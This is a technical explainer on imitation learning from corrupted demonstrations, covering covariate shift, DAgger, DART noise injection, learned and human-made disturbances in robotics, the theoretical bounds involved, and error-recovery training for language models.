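# Training on Corrupted Demonstrations to Teach Recovery from Errors

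## Why flawless demonstrations do not teach recovery

Training on corrupted demonstrations means deliberately putting mistakes into a model's training data, together with the actions or words that correct them. Roboticists use it to keep cars in their lanes and walking robots from falling. More recently, researchers have tried it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping that a model that has seen errors corrected will correct its own. The method addresses a weakness in one of the simplest ways to train a machine, which is to record an expert doing the job well and have the machine copy the expert.

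A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing a task. For a robot, it is a trajectory, the series of situations the expert met and the action the expert took in each. For a language model, it is a written solution. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on demonstrations. Training adjusts a policy (a rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from the current situation) until its choices match the expert's. The robot does not have to move during training, which makes the method cheap and safe.

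Once a policy is in control, its mistakes change the situations it faces next, unlike those of a photo classifier, which don't affect the next photograph. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, the car moves closer to the lane line, and if the expert never drove there, the demonstrations contain no example of steering back. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) describe how a self-driving policy trained only on correct trajectories let a real car drift until it straddled the lane boundary.

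Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the policy's own actions lead it into. It results in compounding error, where each small mistake takes the policy somewhere less familiar and makes another mistake more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. An expert who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the policy can predict the expert very well by repeating the previous action. On the road, if the policy brakes once by mistake, it repeats that action and keeps braking. Testing it on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the fault, because the previous action in those recordings is always the expert's and therefore correct.

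### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Write J(π) for the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) for the expert's. Then

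J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at least once, which is at most Tε over T steps. The other comes from the loss after it leaves. The demonstrations guarantee nothing about the policy's behavior from then on, so it may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, up to T in total.

With ε = 0.01, a policy agrees with the expert 99 times in 100. Over a task of T = 100 steps, it would make one mistake on average if slips did no lasting harm. The bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum total cost of a 100-step task, so it guarantees nothing at that length.

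Actual losses can be smaller. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before, so a slip makes the following outputs wrong until a second slip makes them right again. The expected number of wrong outputs is exactly T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With ε = 0.01, this gives:

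| Task length T | Mistakes if slips do no lasting harm (Tε) | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Worst-case extra cost (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Behaviour cloning can still work if the policy can match the expert exactly and has enough data, because ε then goes to zero and no errors compound. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning solved the benchmarks then in common use, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. In the cases they considered hard, the policy keeps making some errors, and those errors lead to situations the expert never encounters. In a middle regime, the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally, so the demonstrations contain some examples of recovery.

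*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the kind used to train language models, can avoid the quadratic penalty under suitable conditions. In continuous control, however, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Letting the learner drive

The direct remedy is to collect labels in the places where the learner ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

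1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

In some versions, the expert controls a share of the steps, and that share shrinks each round. This keeps the error-prone early policies from filling the data with situations a better policy would never reach.

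Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error rate ε in the situations it visits itself performs at most uTε worse than the expert. Here u is the most that one wrong action can worsen overall performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, so the bound grows with T instead of T². When a mistake can't be repaired, such as when a robot has dropped a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. Corrupted demonstrations have the same limit, because no method can record a recovery that the expert can't perform.

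DAgger is difficult to run, however, and *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons. First, people find the labelling tedious. Spencer and colleagues add that it is mentally hard, because the person has to name the right control quickly without feeling its effect. Second, the policy has to be retrained after every round, and the number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly with T. Third, a half-trained policy has to act in the world and may take a physical robot into dangerous states. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that the policies DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert.

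These drawbacks are why people corrupt demonstrations instead. The expert stays in charge, something pushes the expert off course, and the recording includes the recovery. Laskey and colleagues, for example, added noise to the expert's controls. But when a program or a person injects the errors, somebody has to guess what the learner will get wrong, whereas under DAgger the learner's own errors determine which situations enter the data.

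### The same problem in text

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a tool that trains models on written examples, gives the standard loss as

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎),

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is everything before it. During training, that earlier text comes from the demonstration. When the model is in use, it comes from the model. Researchers on language models call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats it as the same structure as covariate shift in behaviour cloning. The text from which the model must continue is the prefix.

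A multiplication from Wu and colleagues shows what a bad prefix does. To compute 1234 × 5678, the model writes out the four partial products and then adds them up:

- 9872 + 86380 = 96252
- 96252 + 740400 = 836652
- 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652

Suppose the model carries a digit wrongly in the first addition and writes 106252. The next line becomes 106252 + 740400 = 846652, and the last gives 7016652. Both later additions are correct, but the answer is still off by 10,000. To fix it, the model would have to notice that an earlier line is wrong, and it can't learn to do that from flawless solutions because they contain no wrong lines.

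In that example, the slip does damage without making any later step harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that language models also become more error-prone after an error. In their deliberately simple task, the model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and on every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running sum. If a model has a constant accuracy of p per step and never corrects itself, its chance of getting t steps in a row right is pᵗ, so a model with 99% accuracy would have an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. The best model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns.

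To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, even when the history was the same length. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This important exception shows that the models resisted errors, but not necessarily that they repaired them, because an update counted as correct even if it started from a wrong sum, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

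On-policy distillation is a close relative of DAgger in language modelling. A smaller student model writes, and a stronger teacher model indicates at each token what it would have written there. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have used it. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained small models to fix real software bugs over many turns, with student and teacher alternating at random and the teacher supplying the label at every turn. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the problems in the test set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's successful runs alone. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

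Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. When they trained only on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then slowly rose to 0.126. When they trained on the mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that covariate shift accounts for part of the gap.

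The drawbacks carry over too. A stronger model has to run throughout training, and *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher that performs well by itself may give unreliable guidance when it has to continue a student's flawed text. Writing errors and corrections into existing solutions looks simpler. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) also found that the gains from imitating correct solutions level off, and attributed this to the model's inability to recover from errors.

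### What a designer has to decide

Methods for corrupting demonstrations vary widely, but the designer of each has to decide what to perturb, where the corrective label comes from, and which parts of the result the model should learn to reproduce.

A perturbation is a deliberate disturbance to an action (a random push on the steering), a state (a car placed half out of its lane) or a piece of text (a wrong digit in a sum). The corrective label is the action or text that the model should produce afterwards. A human expert may supply it by reacting to the disturbance, or a program may compute it. The label is often easier to get for text, because if a program has replaced a correct step with a wrong one, the original step is the correction.

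A corrupted demonstration contains the mistake as well as the correction, so it is easy to choose the wrong action as the training label. The usual safeguard in robotics is the clean label. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) state the rule in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, where noise is added to the executed action but not to the recorded label. Suppose the expert steers 5 degrees left and the injected noise adds 3. The car turns 8 degrees, but the recorded label is 5 degrees. When the expert then sees that the car is too far left and steers right, that correction is recorded too. The noise changes where the car goes, but the model is not trained to reproduce it.

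For language models the counterpart is the loss mask, which leaves chosen tokens visible to the model but does not train it to produce them. It amounts to one extra factor in the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎),

with mₜ = 0 for the tokens of the injected error and mₜ = 1 for the rest. In Hugging Face's tool, a position with the label −100 drops out of the sum. Wu and colleagues used a mask in their version of the multiplication task. They replaced a correct line with a wrong one, followed it with an exclamation that this was a mistake, and then gave the correct line. The model trained on the exclamation (recognition) and the correct line (correction), but not on the wrong line. It could still read the wrong line, since it had to learn what an error looks like.

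Training on corrupted demonstrations is meant to teach a model to notice its own errors and correct them, but it can also teach the model to imitate the errors it sees. Without a mask or a clean label, training directly rewards imitation, because the loss falls whenever the model gives the wrong step a higher probability. A mask removes that pressure, but the wrong step is still in the prefix when the model writes its correction, and a model that has learned to continue text in the manner it began may write the wrong step again.

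## Adding noise while the expert is acting

Laskey and colleagues called their method DART, short for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories. At each step, a program adds a small random amount to the action the expert chose, and the robot carries out the altered action while the expert keeps steering it back on course.

If the noise is too weak, the robot stays close to the expert's usual path and the recordings contain few recoveries, but if it is too strong, the expert spends the session correcting disturbances that the trained policy would never cause. DART therefore aims for noise that resembles the trained policy's errors.

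### Matching the noise to the policy's errors

The final policy does not exist when recording begins, so DART estimates its errors in rounds:

1. Record a batch of demonstrations with the current noise setting.
2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations collected so far.
3. In each recorded situation, compare the policy's action with the one the expert chose.
4. Reset the noise to resemble those differences, scale it up or down if necessary, and return to step 1.

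After the last round, the final policy trains on the whole collection. The training target is always the clean label.

For continuous controls such as speed and steering, the noise is Gaussian. Its covariance matrix C records how much noise each control receives and whether the noise in different controls tends to go together. Write eₜ for the policy's action minus the expert's action at step t. The new covariance is

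Ĉ = (1/T) · E[ e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + … + e_T e_Tᵀ ],

where T is the number of steps and E is the average over demonstrations recorded with the current noise. Among all Gaussians centred on the expert's action, this one makes the policy's actions most likely.

Suppose a demonstration has two steps and the robot has two controls, speed and steering. The policy's (speed, steering) error is (0.2, 0) at the first step and (0, 0.1) at the second. Squaring and averaging these errors gives Ĉ = diag(0.02, 0.005), a variance of 0.02 for speed and 0.005 for steering. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, about 0.14 for speed and 0.07 for steering.

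This estimate may be too low, because it comes from an early policy in situations close to the expert's path. Laskey and colleagues therefore let the designer supply a guess, α, of the final policy's total squared error over a whole task. Noise with covariance C produces an expected total of T·tr(C), where tr(C) is the sum of the variances, so the scaled covariance is

C_α = α / (T · tr(Ĉ)) · Ĉ.

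In the example, T·tr(Ĉ) is 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. A designer who expects three times as much error sets α to 0.15, and the covariance becomes diag(0.06, 0.015). The typical noise grows by a factor of √3, to about 0.24 for speed and 0.12 for steering, so speed still gets twice as much noise as steering.

The same method works for a robot that picks from a fixed list of actions. The program replaces the expert's choice with a random alternative as often as the policy disagrees with the expert. If they disagree in 3% of situations, the program replaces 3% of the expert's choices.

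Laskey and colleagues justify the procedure with a bound on covariate shift. Let J be the total disagreement between policy and expert over a trajectory, with each step counting between 0 and 1. Then

|E_noisy expert[J] − E_policy[J]| ≤ T · √(½ · KL(p_policy, p_noisy expert)).

The left side is the difference between the disagreement in the training recordings and the disagreement when the policy drives. The KL divergence on the right measures how much the distribution of the policy's trajectories differs from the distribution of the noisy expert's, and it is zero when the two match. The inequality holds because the averages of a quantity between 0 and T under two distributions can differ by at most T times the total variation distance between them, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2).

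Without noise, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation can never produce a trajectory that contains a different action, so a single disagreement between the policy and the expert makes the KL divergence infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, and Laskey and colleagues prove that it lowers the bound whenever the policy makes errors. However, lowering the bound does not guarantee that the shift itself falls, and the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2, because the left side can never exceed T. The proof also assumes that noise does not change how the expert acts, which Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for people.

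### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The first tests used four bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. Each had to move forward without falling. The expert was a neural network already trained on the task with reinforcement learning. To make imitation harder, Laskey and colleagues gave the learners only 50 situation-action pairs from each demonstration.

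DART matched DAgger on all four bodies. Behaviour cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid, as did a version of DAgger that retrained the policy less often to save computation. On Humanoid, DART was three times faster to compute than DAgger, and the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during recording. Laskey and colleagues measured covariate shift directly by comparing how much each policy disagreed with the expert on the training recordings and in situations the policy reached by itself. The gap between the two shrank more slowly under behaviour cloning than under DART or DAgger.

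They also tried isotropic noise, which adds the same amount of independent noise to every control. It performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, and they concluded that the noise level needs optimising. But the comparison put isotropic noise at a disadvantage, because they fixed its variance at 1 for every control, for a total of 3 in Hopper, which has three controls, and 17 in Humanoid, which has seventeen.

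An appendix to the same paper suggests a much lower noise level. Laskey and colleagues generated covariances with random shapes and scaled each to a chosen total variance. With a total of 0.5, randomly shaped noise did about as well as DART, while much lower or higher totals could lead to drastically larger losses. The total variance of the isotropic noise in the main experiment was 6 to 34 times the 0.5 that worked here. The amount of noise seems to have mattered more than its shape, and Zhang and colleagues later found that simple noise at a suitable level could match the iterative methods.

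Some later users have kept the noise and the clean label but skipped the rounds of adjustment. *Support2Sim* (2026) uses a scripted expert to produce 3,000 successful demonstrations per task with a simulated robot arm. In every second demonstration, Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.3 disturbs the arm's seven controls but not the gripper.

In Laskey and colleagues' second experiment, a physical Toyota robot, guided by its camera, had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries out of the way. Four people with robotics experience supplied the demonstrations. Each recorded 10 without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, DART with its measured noise scaled up threefold, and DART with that noise scaled up sixfold. Every final policy trained on 40 demonstrations, and the researchers reset the noise only once, after the first 10.

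The average success rate was 49% for behaviour cloning, 79% for DART with the threefold scaling and 72% with the sixfold scaling. The paper's headline performance increase of 62% is the relative gain from 49% to 79%, and the absolute gain is 30 percentage points. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators, but a 7-point difference among four people is weak evidence.

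### Tasks with more than one right action

DART treats any difference between the policy and the expert as an error, which is a problem when the expert has several good options. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot arm that had to sweep two objects off a table. The expert sometimes started with one object and sometimes with the other. A policy that can represent only one action per situation learns the average of the two and reaches for the empty space between the objects. It then differs from the expert on every demonstration, so DART sets the noise too high, possibly to a dangerous level.

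Their method learns the noise level along with a policy that can represent several alternative actions. As in DART, the stored label is the expert's own action. With a human demonstrator and a real robot arm, this policy succeeded in 91% of trials, compared with 51% for the same kind of policy trained without noise. The single-action policy could not represent the task, so recovery data helped it little. It succeeded in 18% of trials when trained with noise and 7% without.

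Long tasks can inflate the noise in a similar way. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) found in *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation* that DART's policy made large errors in simulated digging and object-moving tasks, and these errors led to strong noise in the next round. They argue that the strong noise spread the demonstrations over too many situations for the policy to learn any of them well. As a result, both the errors and the noise stayed large.

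### What noise costs the demonstrator

Laskey and colleagues expected DART to be less demanding than DAgger, because the demonstrations stay close to what the expert would normally do. In an earlier paper, *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), some of the same researchers had found that people could give highly inconsistent corrections when labelling the actions of a robot that was driving itself. But steering a robot that does not move exactly as directed also takes effort.

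Tahara and colleagues measured that work with three participants, who used a robot arm and a bucket to fill an area with plastic beads. Under DART, the participants controlled every movement. In the other conditions, the arm made the routine movements automatically, and the participants took over for digging and dropping. They rated mental demand and frustration from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

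| | Partly automatic, no noise | Partly automatic, with noise | DART, fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Frustration | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Manual steps | 149 | 158 | 296 |
| Success of the trained policy | 13% | 87% | 7% |

DART looks exhausting in these ratings, but its users also controlled about twice as many steps by hand. The two partly automatic conditions give a better idea of the effect of noise alone. Adding noise left mental demand unchanged and raised frustration by about one point, while the success rate rose from 13% to 87%. With only three people, the ratings are a rough guide at best.

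Another way to reduce the expert's work is to add the noise after the demonstration. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, argue that DART is labour-intensive because the expert has to work against the noise and the whole process has to be repeated to find a good α. In their method, the expert demonstrates without noise. A program then estimates the policy's errors, shifts the recorded robot positions by a similar amount and computes a smooth path back to the original trajectory.

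Wang and Kantor tested this on a simulated three-jointed arm moving among obstacles. They added noise to a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over when the policy is about to fail. After five rounds, the policy succeeded 87.3% of the time without the added noise and 89.3% with it. The gain averaged 2.8 points over all five rounds, about as good as the best fixed noise level they could pick in hindsight. That best level also fell as the policy improved, from 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round to 2 to 4 times by the fourth. This supports DART's premise that noise should track the policy's errors. Because the expert was a planning program, the experiments did not measure how much effort the method saves a person.

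### Learning where to push

Even at the right strength, random noise can fail to reproduce the errors that matter. DART's covariance ignores the sign of an error, so if a policy always steers too far left, DART's noise pushes equally often to the left and to the right, and the pushes partly cancel. If an arm drifts by 0.1 units in the same direction at each of 100 steps and nobody corrects it, it ends up 10 units off course, compared with about 1 unit, typically, if the direction is random at each step. DART also uses the same covariance in every situation, whether the robot is crossing empty space or placing a fragile object.

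Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, replaced the random noise with a second policy that learns how to disturb the operator. The operator controls the arm by hand as usual. At each decision, the perturbing policy receives the robot's observation o and the operator's command a, and produces a disturbance Δ. The robot executes

ã = a + bΔ,

where each component of Δ lies between −1 and 1, and b limits the size. In their experiments the largest disturbance was about 3 millimetres of movement, or 0.01 radians of rotation, per step.

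The perturbing policy trains while the data comes in, and its objective is surprising. The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until the task is complete, so faster completion earns more. A second network, the critic Q, learns to estimate the future reward that follows an executed action. Training then adjusts the perturbing policy to maximise

E[ Q(o, a + bΔ) − λ‖Δ‖² ],

where the last term discourages large disturbances. In other words, training favours disturbances that help the operator finish.

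Li and colleagues give two reasons why a policy trained to help should still provoke useful corrections. Early in the session the critic is inaccurate, so the perturbing policy exploits its mistakes and pushes the robot into bad positions. They also expect the perturbing policy's errors to resemble those of the final policy, because the final policy may be trained on the same objective. The second reason applies better to policies trained by reinforcement learning than to cloned ones, which are not trained to maximise reward. The disturbances shrank during the session, which is consistent with a policy that starts out almost random and gradually becomes more helpful.

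In early trials, the disturbance changed direction too often for operators to react to it properly. Li and colleagues therefore held each disturbance for half a second, or five control steps, which gave the operator time to notice the push and counter it. They held the random noise in their comparison for the same length of time.

They tested the method on three real tasks with a Franka robot arm. In the first, the robot fed a USB-C cable through a hole barely larger than the plug. In the second, it balanced two cubes on top of a third, where a misalignment of a few millimetres would make them fall. In the third, it removed a keycap from a keyboard with a small tool. Three operators collected the data in five separate runs for the cable, nine for the cubes and five for the keycap. Each run produced its own policies, and they tested each policy in 20 trials.

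| Task | How the final policy was trained | Clean demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Behaviour cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable | Offline reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes | Behaviour cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes | Offline reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Keycap | Behaviour cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keycap | Offline reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

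In the reinforcement learning version, a cloned policy proposes four actions and the critic picks the one with the highest estimate. With standard errors of 2 to 9 points, the keycap results do not show a clear difference between learned disturbances and clean demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that the keycap task needs less precision and recovery, and operators completed it 96% of the time without disturbances. Learned disturbances have a clearer advantage on the other two tasks. With the cable, the cloned policies from the five learned-disturbance runs each succeeded in 12 to 16 of 20 trials, compared with 6 to 15 for those from the random-noise runs.

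Operators succeeded almost as often with the learned disturbances as without any. On the cubes, the hardest task, they succeeded in 54% of attempts over the whole session, compared with 58% without disturbances and 45% with random noise. Li and colleagues report that the success rate under the learned disturbances started lower but eventually exceeded the rates in the other two conditions.

To see where the operators' corrections occurred, Li and colleagues divided the cube task into approach, grasp, transport, placement and retreat. They counted a correction when the operator's command moved against the disturbance over the next half-second, and weighted it by the size of the disturbance. With learned disturbances, most of the correction took place during placement, where almost all failures happen. With random noise, much of it took place during the retreat, after the robot had let go of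 the cubes. This difference plausibly explains why learned disturbances produced better policies, but they did not retrain without the placement corrections to see whether the advantage disappeared.

The choice of training label matters here because the data contains both the operator's command and the disturbed action that the robot executed. The critic learns from the executed action, since that action led to the reward. The cloning model inside the method learns from the operator's command, which is the clean label. Li and colleagues do not separately state which action the final cloned policy copies, but it is presumably the command, since the method's cloning model uses it.

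### A second person as the source of disturbance

A disturbance can also come from the surroundings. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person operated a robot while another interfered with the task, which was to pick up a piece of fruit and place it on a plate. The second person moved or turned the fruit when the gripper came within 15 centimetres of it, and sometimes changed the instruction after the robot had picked it up. The operator had to adapt each time. The operator's commands reached the robot unaltered, so no added noise had to be kept out of the labels.

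Huang and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune π0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They collected 120 ordinary demonstrations and 80 disturbed ones, with a similar number of video frames in each set. Across tests with stationary and moving objects, the model trained on ordinary demonstrations averaged a 24% success rate, and the model trained on disturbed ones averaged 89%. A model trained on only about a fifth of the disturbed data still averaged 65%. Each task had just 10 trials.

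Each disturbed demonstration took 40 seconds to record and 15 to label, compared with 25 and 10 for an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues calculate that the two kinds took almost the same amount of human time per frame, but they leave out the second person's time. If both people are present throughout, the disturbed demonstrations take about 70% more human time per frame. Even so, a fifth of the disturbed data would take about 25 minutes of people's time, compared with 70 minutes for the full ordinary set.

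How much of the improvement comes from recovery is less clear, because the disturbed demonstrations also varied the fruit's position and the table's height. The ordinary ones kept the fruit near the middle of the table and the table at one height. In tests with stationary fruit, the model trained on ordinary demonstrations failed every trial when the fruit was elsewhere on the table. With the fruit in its usual place and the table at the standard height, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, compared with 100% for the model trained on disturbed demonstrations. Ordinary demonstrations with more varied starting positions might have closed much of the gap, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

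Their evidence for recovery itself is an illustrated example in which the robot closes its gripper on nothing, adjusts its position and picks up a peach on the second attempt. They attribute this partly to the operators, who sometimes missed a grasp because of the interference and had to try again. They report no success rate for second attempts.

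## How much noise is needed, and what can be proved

Most of the methods in the previous section aim for disturbances that resemble the policy's own errors. Whether they need to depends on what the disturbances teach, and a system whose state is a single number makes this easy to see. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane and u the steering correction, with

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t).

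Without steering, the distance grows by half at every step. The expert steers u = −x, which halves the distance at every step. But if the expert always starts at x = 0, the car never leaves the middle, and every recorded pair of situation and action is (0, 0).

A learner that outputs 0.01 in every situation fits these recordings almost perfectly. On the road, its distance from the middle grows from 0.01 to 0.025 to 0.0475, and reaches about 66 after 20 steps. A learner a hundred times more accurate would reach that distance only about 11 steps later.

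Now suppose a random push moves the car to 0.1 during recording. The expert steers −0.1, which adds the pair (0.1, −0.1) to the data. A learner that fits both pairs learns the slope, which is how the steering should change with the car's position. With the same bias as before, it steers u = −x + 0.01, and the car settles near 0.02.

The learned slope can be inaccurate, since any value between −2.5 and −0.5 stops deviations from growing. But the push has to be large compared with the learner's fitting error. If the learner may be off by 0.01 at each recorded point, a push of 0.1 determines the slope to within 0.2. A push of 0.01 leaves it uncertain by 2, so the learner might still drive off the road. The direction of the push doesn't matter here, since a push to −0.1 gives the same slope even though this learner always drifts the other way.

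### Why expert data alone can fail

A better learning algorithm can't always replace noise. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some unstable systems no algorithm can learn well enough from undisturbed demonstrations alone. The learner sees n such demonstrations, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can't practise. The expert can recover from any small disturbance, but the demonstrations don't show it doing so.

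Write εₙ for the error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's own path, which shrinks as n grows. For every algorithm, there is a system in their family where the error in use is at least

constant × min(2ᵀ εₙ, 1),

where T is again the number of steps. The error can double at each step until it reaches a ceiling. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, every extra step takes twice as many demonstrations to keep this bound where it was, and ten extra steps take 1,024 times as many. The result covers policies that act randomly, change abruptly or remember the past. It also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards without further practice.

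This is a worst case, and the theorem requires a system with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. The lane example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove the bound, because a policy with a memory could compare its last position and action with where the car ended up, work out the multiplier of 1.5, and steer accordingly. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several such strategies for one-dimensional systems.

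They also found that errors can grow in systems that settle down when left alone, provided that the learned policy is smooth and has no memory. In one version of their construction, two systems produce identical demonstrations. Copying the expert's visible actions removes an interaction that kept one of the systems stable, so the learner has to choose a correction, a, for a direction that the demonstrations never show. Errors in that direction multiply by 1.4 + a at each step in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. Whatever value of a the learner chooses, errors in at least one system grow by a factor of at least 1.15 per step. When they simulated a system of this kind, the error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while the error when running the policy rose, and random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

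The same paper also shows that simple behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out. The remedy in these cases is to change the data, and adding noise is an easy way to spread it out.

### What one round of noise guarantees

Zhang and colleagues worked out how much a single round of plain noise can achieve. They assume that the system is incrementally stable while the expert controls it. This means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Take two runs under the expert's control, with states x and x′ and with disturbances d and d′ added to the expert's actions. For some constants c ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1,

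‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ c ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + c Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖dₖ − d′ₖ‖,

where the sum runs over the steps before t. In the lane example, c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so a push of 0.1 leaves a deviation of 0.05 one step later and 0.025 the step after that. The assumption says only that the expert can recover. The learner in that example drove off the road even though its expert met the condition.

The procedure has no rounds and needs no trained policy:

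1. Choose a noise size σ and a share α of demonstrations to record without noise.
2. Record that share normally.
3. In the remaining demonstrations, add a random vector of length at most σ to each of the expert's actions before the robot carries it out.
4. Label every situation with the action the expert intended, and train once on the whole collection.

Their main theorem, for α = 0.5, is

J_traj ≤ K · T · J_demo / σ².

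J_demo is the learner's expected squared error on the recordings, summed over a demonstration. J_traj measures how far the learner strays from the expert in use by summing the squared differences between their states and actions, counting at most 1 per step. K depends on the system but not on T, so the guaranteed bound grows in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially.

As in the slope calculation above, the σ² appears because a larger push makes a given fitting error matter less. Stronger noise is therefore better under the theorem, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the system and the expert's behavior curve, because reactions recorded far from the path may provide little information about the right reaction close to it.

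A more detailed version of the result shows that, under some extra conditions, the noisy demonstrations matter mainly until the learner is accurate enough near the path to stay on it. After that, its error does not grow with T and depends on how well it fits the clean demonstrations. A designer may therefore need only a fixed number of noisy demonstrations, however many clean ones there are.

### Why random noise finds the right directions

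A robot's state can have dozens of dimensions, but random pushes still cover the ones that matter because the learner's mistakes and the injected noise both enter the system through the robot's controls. The system then amplifies or damps both in the same way.

Suppose that, under the expert's control, a deviation in one direction keeps 90% of its size at each step, while a deviation in another keeps 10%. Noise with variance s² enters each direction at every step. The variance of the state settles at s²/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3s² in the first direction and s²/(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 1.01s² in the second. The recorded states therefore spread about 2.3 times as far in the first direction, where a learner's mistakes would also last longer.

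Engineers express this with a matrix called the controllability Gramian, W. For small noise with variance σ² in each control, the covariance of the displaced state is approximately σ²W. Disturbances build up most in the directions where W is large, so those directions receive the most corrective labels. Directions that the controls barely affect receive few labels, but mistakes hardly build up there either.

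Imitation needs less variation than traditional control theory requires. The traditional requirement is variation in every direction, which is sensible when the aim is to identify the whole system. For imitation, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner is accurate along the directions that disturbances can easily reach, the small errors that leak into other directions stay under control on their own.

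This also partly answers the previous section's objection that random noise ignores which way a policy tends to err. If the aim is to learn how the expert's action changes around the path, the noise has to reach far enough in the directions where errors build up, but it doesn't have to reproduce the learner's errors.

### Clean labels and clean demonstrations

Clean labels help prevent the learner from copying the noise. Some reinforcement learning theory instead favors adding noise to the policy and recording the noisy actions, because this gives the data broader coverage. Noise that averages zero would cancel out of the labels with unlimited data, but the learner fits some of it when the number of demonstrations is limited.

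Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, whose six controls each range from −1 to 1. At σ = 1, the noise typically changed each control by about 0.4. They recorded every demonstration with noise, so only the labels differed. Training on the noisy labels severely hurt performance, while training on the clean labels improved it. This is strong evidence for using clean labels, at least when the noise is large.

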